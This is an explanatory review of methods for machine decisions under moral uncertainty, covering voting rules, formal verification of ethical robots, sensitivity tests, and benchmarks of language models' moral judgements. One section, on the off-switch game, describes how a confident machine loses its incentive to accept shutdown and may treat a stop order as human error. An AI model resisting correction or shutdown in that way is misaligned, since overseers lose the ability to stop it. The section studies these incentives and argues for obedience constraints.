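Szabo and colleagues propose two replacements. The highest median rule picks the action with the highest credence-weighted median score. Here the medians are −1 and −2, so the robot goes to the left room. The trimmed mean discards the highest and lowest scores before averaging. Trimming 5 per cent of the credence from each end removes the deontological scores, and the robot again goes left. Szabo and colleagues prove that expected choiceworthiness is fanatical to the greatest possible degree and that the highest median is not fanatical at all. The trimmed mean avoids the most extreme form of fanaticism.

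Both remedies work by ignoring some of what is at stake. With only two theories, the median rule always follows the one with more than half the credence. A theory with 51 per cent that slightly preferred an action would therefore prevail even if the other theory regarded the action as an atrocity. This is easier to defend if credences represent shares of public support, as they do for Szabo and colleagues, who worry that society would not accept a robot controlled by a tiny minority's view. If credences represent one person's doubts, a 1 per cent chance of committing a grave wrong may be a good reason to hold back, just as a 1 per cent chance of a crash is a good reason not to board a plane.

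The figure of −10,000 also needs a defence. Szabo and colleagues use it to represent the force of an obligation, and they assume that the two theories share a scale. Without a reason for that assumption, multiplying one theory's scores by 1,000 is as arbitrary as doubling Tom's utilities when he and Ida disagreed about the concert.

### Letting theories vote

In *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, Ecoffet and Lehman (2020) assume that some moral theories have no common scale. They want each theory's influence to depend only on its credence, and they developed two voting methods for learning agents.

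In the first, Nash voting, each theory is represented by a separate learner, trained to vote in the way that best serves that theory's aims. Every learner starts with the same budget to spend on votes for or against the available actions. The program multiplies each learner's votes by the credence in its theory, adds up the results for each action and takes the action with the highest total.

In the second, variance voting, theories cannot vote tactically. The program converts each theory's scores to a common spread and then adds them:

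vote for a = Σ credence × (score for a − average score) / standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how widely a theory's scores vary, calculated over the situations the agent expects to meet.

Ecoffet and Lehman tested both methods on simple grid versions of the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will hit a group of people unless the agent intervenes. In one version, the agent can push a large man onto the track, divert the trolley towards two people, or do nothing. The table uses Ecoffet and Lehman's scores for a group of ten. The votes are recalculated as if this were the only situation the agent would meet, with a credence of 0.5 in each theory.

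| Action | Utilitarian score | Deontological score | Variance vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push the man | −1 | −4 | −0.27 |
| Divert the trolley | −2 | −1 | **0.49** |
| Do nothing | −10 | 0 | −0.21 |

Diverting the trolley is neither theory's first choice, but it wins as a compromise when the credence in utilitarianism is between about 23 and 88 per cent. Under Nash voting, the agent almost never chose it, because the theory with more credence won by spending its entire voting budget on its preferred action. For the same reason, the stakes in a single dilemma did not affect the result of the vote, so a theory with 51 per cent credence prevailed whether the trolley threatened two people or many more. The stakes had some effect when the agent faced two dilemmas in a row, because a theory could save its votes for the more serious one. Training was often unstable.

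Variance voting has its own flaw, because adding an option that no theory would choose can change the result. In the simplest dilemma, the agent either diverts the trolley towards one person or lets it hit ten. Ecoffet and Lehman added a "doomsday" action that scored −300 under utilitarianism and −10 under deontology. This greatly increases the spread of the utilitarian scores, so rescaling them shrinks the difference between one victim and ten to almost nothing. If this is the only situation the agent will meet, utilitarianism needs a credence of more than 50 per cent to win without the doomsday action, and about 77 per cent with it. The extra action did not affect Nash voting in their test.

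No voting method can avoid every such problem. Kenneth Arrow proved that a voting method without an element of chance must follow a single voter if it never picks an option that every voter thinks worse than another and never changes its choice between two options because of a third. Variance voting meets the first condition but fails the second, so adding an emergency function to a robot could change how it behaves in ordinary situations where it would never use that function. A designer could remove the doomsday action before the vote because both theories rank it last, but Ecoffet and Lehman do not see how to extend this remedy to more complex cases.

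### Hypothetical retrospection

Hansson instead proposes imagining looking back on a decision from each of its possible outcomes and asking whether it would still seem justified. Suppose someone can either have an apple or toss a coin for a holiday in Hawaii. Hansson recommends the coin, because someone who tosses it and loses can still say that the chance was worth taking, while someone who takes the apple cannot defend having passed up the chance.

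Kolker and colleagues turned this into a procedure:

1. List the possible outcomes of each action, with their probabilities.
2. For each outcome, state the argument that the action was acceptable even though it led there.
3. Let an outcome of a rival action attack this argument if it did better by some moral theory and the rival action could also have been expected to do better by that theory.
4. Add up the probabilities of the outcomes whose arguments face an attack. The total is the action's non-acceptability, and the machine chooses the action with the lowest total.

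The second condition in step 3 prevents attacks on reasonable gambles. Losing the coin toss is worse than having an apple, but the apple was not the better prospect, so it cannot attack the gamble.

Their main example is a university library system that could recommend a book to a student the night before a test. Its only evidence that the book is useful comes from records of what other students borrowed. If the system recommends the book, there is a 0.6 chance that the student uses it. She passes with probability 0.7 if she uses it and 0.3 if she does not, so the recommendation raises her overall chance of passing from 0.3 to 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.54.

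| What counts | Non-acceptability of recommending | Non-acceptability of staying silent |
|---|---|---|
| Only whether she passes | 0 | 0.7 |
| Passing, and a rule against misusing data | 1 | 0.7 |

In the first row, the only outcome under attack is that the system stays silent and the student fails. In the second row, every outcome of recommending is also under attack, because the system has certainly misused the data. The system therefore stays silent, although a machine that maximised the expected number of passes would recommend the book.

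The disagreement comes entirely from the second theory. If expected utility is the only theory, nothing can attack the action with the highest expected utility, because an attacker must have a higher expected utility than its target. The procedure then always gives the same answer as maximising expected utility.

Once the rule is in place, the size of the benefit hardly matters. Suppose recommending the book made a pass certain and staying silent left the student a 1 per cent chance of passing. The non-acceptability scores would be 1 and 0.99, so the system would still stay silent. Subtracting a penalty for misusing data would make the trade-off explicit. If a pass is worth 1, the system recommends the book as long as the penalty is below 0.24.

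However, the best policy can still break a rule. In the longer version of the insulin dilemma, adding a ban on stealing raised the non-acceptability of taking the insulin from 0.109 to 0.237, but taking it remained the best policy.

Another problem is that the formula in the later paper multiplies each outcome's probability by the number of attacks on it, which is not the same as the probability of facing an attack. If the modeller splits one attacking outcome into two that differ only in the weather, the number of attacks doubles although nothing morally important has changed. Adding the probabilities, as in step 4, avoids this.

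### Why a maximiser might accept correction

All these methods combine moral views before the machine acts. A designer may also want people to be able to stop it afterwards, but a maximiser seems to have a reason to resist, since it cannot achieve its goal once it is switched off. "The Off-Switch Game", by Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan, Pieter Abbeel and Stuart Russell, models a machine that is unsure what its objective should be. The machine can act, switch itself off, or propose the action and let a person decide. The person's decision is evidence about whether the action is good, so the machine may do better by its own standard if it leaves the switch alone.

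Suppose an action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4.

- Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2.
- Switching off is worth 0.
- Deferring to a person who knows the true value is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, because the person permits the action only when it is good.

People make mistakes. If the person gives the wrong answer at rate e, deferring is worth

0.6 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.4 × 20 × e = 6 − 14e

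This is better than switching off only while e is below 6/14, or about 0.43.

The main criticism is that the incentive to defer shrinks as the machine becomes more certain. The threshold of 0.43 depends on the machine's 40 per cent chance of being wrong. If it becomes 90 per cent sure that the action is good, acting at once is worth 7 and deferring is worth 9 − 11e, so it defers only to someone who errs less than 18 per cent of the time. At 99 per cent the limit is about 2 per cent, and at 100 per cent the machine gains nothing by deferring.

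This can do harm when the machine is confident but wrong. A machine can learn everything its model allows it to learn from people and still be wrong, because the model leaves out something they care about. It will then treat an order to stop as a human error. Ryan Carey made this point in 2018 with examples in which a programmer's mistake in the reward function removed the machine's incentive to obey a shutdown command. The argument therefore gives the least protection when a machine is confidently mistaken, which is when people most need to stop it.

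Szabo and Modgil make another objection, that proposals of this kind assume people already know what they want. In their example, Sally is planning a holiday with an AI assistant. She prefers Malaga because of its smaller carbon footprint, until the assistant reminds her that she usually insists on good-value hotels, which favours Lanzarote. She replies that sustainability matters more this time because she won't be in the hotel much. She works out her preference during the conversation, so the assistant could not have learned it just by watching her.

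They see such dialogue as a better way to align a machine with people's values. But the dialogue also means the person's judgment is no longer independent of the machine. If ChatGPT's advice can change people's views on sacrificing one life to save five, an assistant that argues for its own proposal may raise the error rate e without either side detecting it.

A designer can make obedience a constraint, so that the machine must stop when told to, however confident it is that it should act. Suppose the machine is 99 per cent sure that an action is good and the person errs 10 per cent of the time. If the machine's confidence is justified, deferring to the person is worth 8.89 and acting without deferring is worth 9.7, so deferring loses 0.81. If the true chance that the action is good is only 60 per cent, deferring is worth 4.6 and acting without deferring is worth −2, so deferring gains 6.6.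 The constraint is worth having if the designer thinks there is more than about an 11 per cent chance that the true figure is 60 per cent rather than 99.

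## Proving properties of the decision rule and testing its numbers

An assessor of a decision rule must check whether the program follows the rule, whether the program's model of the world is accurate, and whether the rule is morally right. Suppose a designer proves that a care system always phones an old man's daughter when it estimates the chance of a fall at above 4 per cent. If he falls behind the sofa, where the motion sensor cannot detect him, the estimate may stay too low to trigger a call, and he may lie on the floor all night. Even with a perfect sensor, 4 per cent may be the wrong threshold.

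Formal proof can show that a program follows its rule, but only for a given model of the world, and it cannot show that the rule is right. Charisi, Dennis and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems*, divide the work similarly into specifying what a system should do, verifying that it does so, and validating that the specification is what people want. The main alternative to proof is testing over a wide range of situations. A proof covers every case in the model, whereas testing covers only the cases someone tries but can use the real machine. (For trained neural networks, which have no written rule to check, assessors rely mainly on behavioural tests.)

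Model checking, the most popular kind of formal verification, automatically tests whether a formal model of a system has a stated property. The checker follows every sequence of events the model allows. If one breaks the property, the checker reports it as a counterexample.

### The consequence engine

In 2014, Alan Winfield and colleagues built a robot with a "consequence engine", a component that simulates the outcome of each available action and picks the safest. *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (Dennis, Fisher and Winfield, 2015) describes how it works when a person is walking towards a hole. For each action, the engine predicts what will happen to the person and to the robot, and scores each of them 0 for staying safe, 4 for a collision and 10 for falling in. If the person is equally safe whatever the robot does, the robot may take any action that is safe for itself. Otherwise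 it must take one of the actions with the least bad outcome for the person. The robot normally avoids bumping into people, but it will block someone's path to keep them out of the hole, because a collision has a lower score than a fall.

Winfield and colleagues tested the engine with small robots playing the humans. When one "human" was in danger, the robot diverted it every time. When two were in danger, the robot saved at least one in about 58 per cent of runs and both in 9 per cent.

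In Robohub's *How ethical is your ethical robot?* (2015), Winfield reports the philosopher Rebecca Reilly-Cooper's view that any plausible moral theory gives consequences some weight, so the harm-minimising robot can attend to one kind of moral consideration. It does not follow that the robot can choose the right action all things considered. Winfield adds that the robot has no choice about minimising harm, since its designers hard-coded the rule. A proof that the robot minimises harm would therefore not settle whether it should follow that rule.

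### Verifying the engine

Dennis and colleagues wanted to check the engine with AJPF, a model checker for agent programs that run in Java. The original program was in Python and combined several distances and dangers into one weighted sum, so they wrote a new version closer to the simple scoring scheme. The new version first selects the actions with the lowest total score for humans, then narrows these to the ones with the lowest score for the robot.

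They placed this version in a simulated 5 × 5 grid with a hole in the middle. The robot could reach any square in one move, and each of two humans had a 50 per cent chance of moving towards the hole at each step. The checker proved that the robot always reaches its goal. It could not prove that the humans never fall in, because the hole sometimes lies between the robot and a human, and the robot cannot cross it.

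Dennis and colleagues then added signals for when a human was in danger and when the robot had a safe path to that human. They used these to prove that a human in danger never falls into the hole if the robot has a safe path to them. They had not necessarily expected this to hold for both humans, since the robot might have to choose between them. It held because the robot always began by moving to the same far corner, and whenever both humans moved together, the hole blocked its safe path to the second. If the robot had chosen at random among equally good squares, the outcome would have been different.

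AJPF allows each human's step to happen or not, without assigning it a probability. To get probabilities, Dennis and colleagues exported the model to another checker, PRISM, which calculated that the first human never falls in and the second falls in with probability 0.71875.

| Result with two humans | Grid model | Physical robots |
|---|---|---|
| At least one saved | 100% | about 58% |
| Both saved | 28% | 9% |

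PRISM's figures are correct for the grid, but the grid is a poor model of the experiment. In the experiment, the robot needed time to cross the floor, and the "humans" moved steadily towards the hole. The engine also looks only one action ahead, which Dennis and colleagues list among its limitations, so it could not take into account that moving to the far corner would put the second human out of reach.

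They also checked the engine without the grid. They gave it four abstract actions, each with any combination of four bad outcomes: the human or the robot falling into the hole, and the human or the robot colliding with something. That makes 16 sets of outcomes for each action and 65,536 combinations in all. The checker proved that if the chosen action puts the human in the hole, every other action does too. It also proved that the engine lets the robot fall in only if each alternative would do the same or would harm the human.

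These results hold however humans move, but they depend on the scores and the number of people. The engine is meant to add up the scores of everyone affected. With three people present, bumping into all of them scores 12, or 4 for each collision, while letting one person fall into the hole scores 10. The engine would therefore let that person fall, although it could have kept everyone out of the hole. So the proof for one human does not extend to more than one person. Whether three collisions are worse than a fall is a moral question, which the designers settled when they chose the scores 4 and 10.

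### Checking the robot's own program

In *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots*, Bremner, Dennis and colleagues conclude from this earlier study that it is hard to extract an accurate model from ethical code that is tightly embedded in a larger program. They put the ethical decisions in a separate module, written in a restricted style of Python that a tool translates automatically for the checker. As a test code of ethics, they used Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which put human safety first, obedience second and the robot's own safety third. They chose the laws because these are familiar and simple, and say the laws are not a viable code of machine ethics.

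The module compares tasks instead of adding up scores. Arbitrary numbers can give a model checker infinitely many cases to search, whereas a comparison has only three results: one task is better, the other is better, or they are tied. The number of cases still grows quickly. Comparing two tasks under three laws gives 3³ = 27 combinations. Three tasks form three pairs, so there are nine comparisons and 3⁹ = 19,683 combinations, not counting the rules for breaking ties. The checker proved each law in under a minute with two tasks, but the researchers stopped it after a week with three.

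Bremner and colleagues also failed at first to prove that the robot always selects a task. The checker could supply impossible comparisons, such as task 1 being safer than task 2, task 2 safer than task 3, and task 3 safer than task 1. No task is then the best, so the module selects none. Real distances cannot produce such a circle here, because the module treats two tasks as tied only when both are good enough, not whenever they are close. The researchers therefore added the assumption that the comparisons are consistent. The checker then proved that the robot always selects a task and proved all three laws, taking between 64 and 76 hours for each. These proofs apply only while the assumption holds, and Bremner and colleagues suggest monitoring such assumptions while the robot runs.

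The proofs do not cover the definition of "good enough". In most of the experiments, a person counted as safe at 1.5 metres from the danger. One experiment used 1 metre instead, with an added rule favouring early arrival, and the robot intercepted the person much closer to the danger. The proofs of Asimov's laws hold for either distance, because the checker takes the results of the comparisons as given. Bremner and colleagues say that nobody can show that a robot in an unpredictable world always does the right thing, but a proof can show that it acts for the right reasons, which here means the reasons its designers specified.

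The specification can contain mistakes too. Bremner and colleagues' printed formula for the first law swaps the two tasks, so by the paper's own definition of the symbols, it rules out choosing a task that keeps the human safer than the alternative. In Dennis and colleagues' printed formula about humans in danger, the brackets make the condition "always in danger and always within reach". Nobody is in danger at the start, so the formula is true however the robot behaves. The explanations beside both formulas give the intended meaning, so these are probably misprints. But a checker can prove a badly written formula as easily as a good one, so an assessor should also give the checker a faulty program and confirm that the proof fails.

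### Deriving a machine's obligations

A designer can verify only the properties she thinks of. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas, in *Generating Deontic Obligations From Utility-Maximizing Systems*, start from the machine instead and work out which obligations its utility function implies. They use deontic logic, the formal logic of obligation and permission. In their version, a machine ought to ensure A if every optimal action guarantees A. To check a possible obligation, their program does the following:

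1. It finds the optimal first actions by solving the Markov decision process.
2. For each of these, it makes a copy of the model in which that is the only first action available.
3. It uses PRISM to check whether A holds in every copy. If so, the machine has the obligation.

In one dilemma, Hal can take his neighbour Carla's insulin. If their lives have equal weight, the only optimal action is to take it at once, which gives Carla a 0.25 chance of dying. The machine therefore has an "obligation" to ensure that Carla has at least a 25 per cent chance of dying, a rule nobody would write on purpose. The expected utility of −5 does not show this, because the total would be the same if the whole risk fell on Hal. An assessor who reads the obligation as a sentence is much more likely to ask whether Carla agreed.

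Shea-Blymyer and Abbas give the example of a nurse robot. Its designer might check that the robot ought to help a patient, and then be surprised to find that it also ought to have at least a 40 per cent chance of speeding away afterwards. A reward for visiting many patients could have this effect even if it didn't explicitly reward speed. The designer might see nothing wrong with the reward but would immediately object to the behaviour.

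These obligations describe what optimal behaviour guarantees and are not moral duties. The logic even counts anything certain to happen as obligatory. It also rules out conflicting obligations, so a list of the machine's obligations cannot show that it faced a dilemma. The list is accurate only if the machine finds the optimal action, which a planner using approximations may not do.

The list is also far too long to read. It can contain more than 100,000 formulas even with a low limit on their length, and most are trivial. One randomly generated obligation concerned a wall square that the agent could never enter. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas therefore built a tool that learns which obligations a designer finds interesting. In a pilot study, four computer science graduate students examined an agent that had to cross a small grid without falling off a cliff. Each student rated ten random obligations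 from 0 to 100, then rated 20 more that the tool suggested one at a time. In the final test, which mixed ten new suggestions with ten random obligations, the suggestions scored 66 on average and the random ones 13.

This is a large difference, but the study had only four participants and the grid had no ethical content. The study also measured interest, not whether anyone found a mistake. The tool tended to return to features that a participant had already liked, so it might miss the unexpected obligation that a designer most needs to see. A better test would put a deliberate error in the rewards and measure whether people find it sooner with the tool than without it.

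The original logic covered only what the machine's next action guarantees. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2024), in *Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, extend it to whole policies and to models with tens of thousands of states, and give a method for changing a policy that fails to meet an obligation. In their example, a drone carrying biohazardous material earns 10 points at a hospital and loses 1 point everywhere else, so it takes the shortest route. To protect a children's playground, the designer leaves the rewards alone and adds an obligation that the drone avoid the playground with at least a specified probability. The designer cannot require certainty, because the drone moves in the intended direction only 70 per cent of the time. If the required probability is 75 per cent, up to one flight in four may cross the playground. Setting that figure is as much a moral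 choice as setting a penalty would be, but the children's parents can understand the figure and object to it.

### Properties to check when nobody agrees on the answer

Many moral dilemmas have no agreed solution, so nobody can specify the correct output for a program. A common response is to let the people affected choose and rank the values, and then approve the design. In *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, Dennis and Fisher (2024) argue that approval is not enough, using the example of a smart home developed in one of their own projects.

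The home followed the principle of double effect, which forbids using a bad consequence as the means to a good one. In a fire at night, having the lights on had a utility of −1, because it uses resources, and people being safe had a utility of 10. People needed the lights to see their way out, so the program classed having the lights on as a bad means to a good end and would not evacuate the house. Adding the utilities gives 10 − 1 = 9, which favours evacuating.

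As printed, the model blocks the evacuation for another reason. The program does not allow any intended consequence to have negative utility, and the lights being on is an intended consequence of switching them on. The team could not agree on a remedy. Dennis and Fisher now lean towards treating the use of resources as a later effect of the lights being on, which would remove both objections without changing either number. Residents could easily have approved the original model, because each line looks like common sense.

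Dennis and Fisher propose checking two kinds of property. The first concerns the machine's reasoning, for example that it always chooses the least bad option according to its own theory. The smart home could pass this check because it applied its principle correctly. The second concerns the rule itself and uses scenarios where the right answer is clear. The smart home fails one such check, that it always evacuates people in a fire, regardless of the time of day or other circumstances.

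They also check scenarios in which an uncrewed aircraft has to make an emergency landing. Its principles are, from most to least important, to avoid harming people, animals, itself and property. The possible landing sites are an empty field, an empty public road, a field with power lines and a field with people in it. The checker went through every combination of available sites and confirmed, for instance, that the aircraft lands on the road only if there is no empty field. But the road and the power lines both count as risks to property, so the principles do not rank one above the other. A designer who thinks hitting power lines is worse has to add a principle.

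An assessor can also check a utilitarian machine for general properties without solving any dilemma. The machine should never choose an option that is worse for everyone than another available one, and increasing someone's risk should never improve an option's score. These checks would have exposed two faults in the route planner by Geisslinger and colleagues. It could pass a cyclist in a way that was more dangerous for both car and cyclist than an available alternative, and it could score an option better for raising the risk to a pedestrian who was partly responsible for the danger.

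Dennis and Fisher also consider a machine that learns its users' values over time. Approval before delivery cannot cover values it learns later, so they suggest that the machine recheck itself against standard scenarios and report any conflict.

### Sensitivity in the insulin case

A proof takes the utilities and probabilities as given, while a sensitivity test varies them to see when the choice changes. In the dilemma as Kolker and colleagues model it, each death counts as −10. If Carla's death counts w times as much as Hal's, the expected utility of taking the insulin is

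0.15 × (−10) + 0.15 × (−10w) + 0.1 × (−10 − 10w) = −2.5 − 2.5w

Waiting endangers only Hal, so its value is −6 over one hour and −8.4 over two, whatever w is. Taking the insulin stops being best when its loss, 2.5 + 2.5w, reaches 6 or 8.4. This happens at w = 1.4 over one hour and at about w = 2.36 (rounded earlier to 2.4) over two. Waiting an hour and then taking it has a value of −6 + 0.4 × (−2.5 − 2.5w) = −7 − w, which is never the highest.

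| w | Take at once | Wait one hour | Wait two hours | Wait, then take |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −5.0 | −6.0 | −8.4 | −8.0 |
| 1.4 | −6.0 | −6.0 | −8.4 | −8.4 |
| 2 | −7.5 | −6.0 | −8.4 | −9.0 |
| 2.36 | −8.4 | −6.0 | −8.4 | −9.4 |
| 3 | −10.0 | −6.0 | −8.4 | −10.0 |

When w is between 1.4 and 2.36, the choice depends on how far ahead the machine plans. The designer does not need an exact value for w. If she is sure that it lies between 1 and 2, a machine that plans for both hours should take the insulin. She only has to check the two ends of that range, because the values change linearly with w.

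Hal's hourly chance of dying, 0.6, should be tested in the same way. If the weights are equal and the results of taking the insulin stay the same, taking it is better than waiting when the chance is above 0.5 over one hour, or above about 0.29 over two. But varying one number at a time can miss a problem. Over two hours, taking the insulin is still better if only w rises to 2 or only the hourly chance falls to 0.45. If both change, taking it is worth −7.5 and waiting about −7.0, so the machine should wait.

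Kolker and colleagues' longer version of the dilemma is much more sensitive to w. They report expected utilities of −8.93 for Hal and −1.10 for Carla if Hal takes the insulin, and −10.21 and 0 if he waits. On these figures, a machine that maximised expected utility would rank waiting above taking the insulin once w passed about 1.16. The −10.21 is also suspicious, because if a death still counts as −10, Hal's expected utility cannot be lower than −10, even if he is certain to die. If the correct figure is −10 and the others are right, waiting is slightly better even with equal weights, since taking the insulin totals −10.03. Checking that every number lies within its possible range is quick, and here it affects which option ranks first.

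### How large a gap makes a ranking secure

Suppose a machine estimates that option A is worth 10 and option B is worth 7, and each estimate is within e of the truth. A may be worth as little as 10 − e, and B as much as 7 + e. A is certain to be better only if 10 − e is greater than 7 + e, which means the gap of 3 must be greater than 2e. In general, the ranking of two options is certain to be correct only when the gap between their estimates exceeds 2e.

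In the two-hour insulin dilemma with equal weights, taking the insulin at once beats the next-best option by 3, so it remains the best choice if every estimate is within 1.5 of the truth. Over one hour the lead is 1, so the errors must be below 0.5, equivalent to 5 percentage points in the chance of one death. In the longer version, the reported totals for taking the insulin and waiting differ by about 0.18, so an error of 1 percentage point in each could reverse their order.

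If some estimates are more reliable than others, the gap has to exceed the sum of the two error limits. The medicine drone's slow route was certain to be worth 3 and its fast route was estimated to be worth 4, so the choice was secure as long as the error in the fast route's value was below 1. The rule can also be too cautious when the same mistake affects both options. If every death should count as −12 instead of −10, all the values in the insulin dilemma are multiplied by 1.2 and the ranking stays the same.

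The designer can estimate the error limit e for a probability from past records, but not for w, because people disagree about what its true value would be. She has to test w across the range of views she considers reasonable. If the choice changes within that range, someone has to make the moral decision, because better data about insulin will not settle it.

When factual errors could change the ranking, the leading option is still the best guess, and the machine can lose at most 2e minus the gap by choosing it. In the one-hour dilemma, if each estimate could be wrong by 1, the most it can lose is 2 − 1 = 1, or a tenth of a death. Gathering more information is worthwhile only if doing so would cause a smaller loss than that.

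## Testing how the system behaves

To infer a language model's objective from its behaviour, an assessor can ask for its moral judgements, make it choose between options, or give it a simulated task and watch what it does.

Suppose a care system runs on such a model. The model may answer no when asked whether it is wrong to wake a daughter because her parent may have fallen. This shows how it answers a question. It may choose phoning her over waiting when offered the two options, which shows how it ranks two descriptions when nothing depends on the answer. In a simulated night with an unclear sensor reading and an instruction not to bother the family, the same model may do nothing. This test is the closest of the three to the real job, but many different objectives could have led to the same inaction.

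Economists distinguish stated preferences, which people report, from revealed preferences, which they show through what they do. In *Alignment Revisited* (2025), a model's stated preferences are the principles it gives in reply to general questions, and its revealed preferences are its decisions in detailed scenarios. *Mind the Gap* (2026) notes that the two often diverge in both language models and people. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) sets a stricter standard by requiring 20 models to carry out the tasks they chose.

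### The Greatest Good Benchmark

*The Greatest Good Benchmark* (Marraffini, Cotton and colleagues, 2025) provides an early baseline for stated judgements. It tested 15 models, mostly from 2023 and 2024, on the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale, a psychological questionnaire with nine statements to rate from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). Five measure impartial beneficence, for example that it is wrong to keep money one does not need when it could help others a great deal. The other four measure acceptance of instrumental harm, such as letting innocent people die if this saves more people overall. A strict utilitarian should agree with both kinds.

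| Respondent | Impartial beneficence | Instrumental harm |
|---|---|---|
| People (average of 282) | 3.65 | 3.31 |
| GPT-4 | 3.64 | 2.04 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 3.13 | 2.97 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 3.15 | 1.53 |
| Gemma 1.1 7B | 6.14 | 2.42 |

Ten of the 14 models with a usable score on beneficence were significantly above the human average, and nine of the 11 with a usable score on harm were significantly below it. Most models therefore favoured helping strangers but rejected harming anyone to do it, which matches neither utilitarianism nor ordinary opinion. Larger models were closer to the human average on beneficence. Combining the two scores into a single "utilitarian score" would hide the difference between them. Gemma's scores, for example, average 4.28, which looks like mild agreement with both.

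The wording of the instructions affected the answers, so Marraffini and colleagues averaged the results from six versions, some with the scale reversed. Reversing the scale cancels out a tendency to pick high numbers, but it can also make that tendency look like a neutral opinion. A model that always answered 6 would score 6 on the normal scale and 2 on the reversed one, giving an average of 4, which is neutral. Its scores would vary widely, however, and the researchers discarded five of their 30 measurements because of high variance.

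Each model gave 240 answers about instrumental harm, but to only four statements, so the effective sample is smaller than 240. The researchers therefore tested nine of the models on 90 new statements. In 17 of 18 comparisons, they could rule out a change of more than one point in the average. One point is a wide margin, since Claude 3 Opus and the human sample differ by only 0.34 on instrumental harm.

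### Models in groups

A model that answers cautiously alone may not do so in discussion with others. In *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (2025), Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues tested GPT-4.1, Llama 3.3, Gemma 3, Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and QwQ. Each model rated how acceptable certain acts were in moral dilemmas, first alone and then in a group of two or three copies of itself. The copies discussed each dilemma for six rounds, trying to agree, and then each gave a private rating.

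Models in groups gave more utilitarian ratings than lone models, with a pooled effect of 0.31. The change came from personal dilemmas, in which someone directly harms one person to help others, for example by pushing him. The effect in these dilemmas was 0.594, while impersonal dilemmas, such as those that involve flipping a switch, showed no significant change. These figures are logarithms of odds ratios, so an effect of 0.594 means the odds of a rating above any given level were about 1.8 times as high in groups. If a lone model had a 50 per cent chance of rating a sacrifice above 4 out of 7, the chance in a group would be about 64 per cent.

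The effect on personal dilemmas was 0.712 for pairs and 0.572 for groups of three, a difference that was not significant. Estimates for individual models ranged from 0.57 for GPT-4.1 to 1.65 for Gemma 3. For GPT-4.1, only groups of three showed a significant change.

Groups of people show a similar shift, which earlier research attributes to greater sensitivity to consequences. Keshmirian and colleagues argue that the models differ from people and from one another, with some groups of models becoming less sensitive to moral rules and others more impartial. Their evidence for greater impartiality is confusing, because the text reports a significant pooled rise in impartial beneficence while the table shows a fall in five of the six models, significant in three. Elsewhere the paper describes negative estimates as increases, so some signs may be wrong. As printed, the table supports a simpler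 account, because acceptance of instrumental harm rose significantly in five models.

It is also unclear how much of the effect comes from discussion and how much from extra reasoning. Having a single copy reconsider its answer six times would help separate the two. Either way, a hospital that plans to use three models together should test them as a group.

### How the scoring affects the result

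Ratings leave out a model's reasons, so some tests ask for a written analysis and score it against a rubric, a list of points that a good answer should include. MoReBench, by Chiu and colleagues, has 1,000 moral dilemmas with rubrics written by philosophers, and another model judges whether an answer covers each point. Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, argue that this method makes models look worse than they are. For 100 cases, they asked models to write the rubric themselves, as the philosophers had, and checked how much of the human rubric each model's version covered.

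| Model | Open-ended answer | Model's own rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 70.9% | 89.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 68.2% | 88.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.9% | 83.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 53.5% | 86.2% |

The models had evidently learned many of the points that their answers left out. Zhu and Lazar add that a good analysis does not have to mention every relevant point. They also found that 44 per cent of the human rubrics broke MoReBench's requirement that criteria be general, and rewriting these raised the models' scores by 18.4 points on average.

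However, writing a rubric may be too easy a test. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, beat Gemini 2.5 Pro at writing rubrics but did far worse in open-ended answers. Models also tend to include more points than the philosophers did, and a longer list is more likely to contain any given point. Listing the old man's safety and his daughter's sleep does not show that a model can weigh one against the other. A designer who needs a model to decide between them should score its decision as well as its list.

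### Fitting a utility function to choices

A model's choices can show how it weighs one outcome against another. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, from receiving a kayak to an asteroid striking the Earth, and asked 23 models which of two they would prefer. The researchers usually asked each question ten times and presented the options in both orders. The share of answers favouring outcome x over y estimates the probability that the model chooses x.

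They then looked for utilities that would reproduce these probabilities. Their method treats an outcome's utility as varying randomly around an average μ with standard deviation σ:

P(x chosen over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ(x)² + σ(y)²))

Φ converts the gap between the averages, relative to the amount of random variation, into a probability. If the averages are 1 and 0 and each variance (σ²) is 0.5, the model should choose x with probability Φ(1), or about 84 per cent of the time. A computer program adjusts every μ and σ until the predictions fit the observed choices as closely as possible. Since 500 outcomes form 124,750 pairs, the program concentrates on pairs whose utilities seem close or whose outcomes it has seldom compared. The fit is tested on how well it predicts choices that the program did not use.

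The fit improved with model size. Larger models also came closer to valuing a lottery at the expected utility of its outcomes. In open-ended questions, the largest models chose their highest-utility option more than 60 per cent of the time.

The fitted utilities also contained trade-offs that no designer had chosen. GPT-4o's choices implied that one life in Japan was worth roughly ten in the United States, although its answers to direct questions may contradict this. Such unequal weighting conflicts with the utilitarian principle of counting everyone equally.

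A model can have a consistent utility function and still be far from utilitarian. Mazeika and colleagues, for example, fitted the utility of a quantity N with the curve U = a ln(N) + b. On this curve, going from 10 lives to 100 adds the same utility as going from 1 to 10. A model that maximised the expected value of such a function would save 10 people for certain rather than take an even chance of saving 1 or 99, although the gamble saves 50 on average.

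### Preference cycles

Some sets of choices fit no utility function at all. Suppose the care system prefers phoning the daughter to sending a neighbour, sending a neighbour to waiting, and waiting to phoning the daughter. A utility function would need

U(phone) > U(neighbour) > U(wait) > U(phone)

so U(phone) would have to be greater than itself. Cycles can also be costly. If the system would pay a small fee for each switch to an option it prefers, three switches would leave it where it started, with less money.

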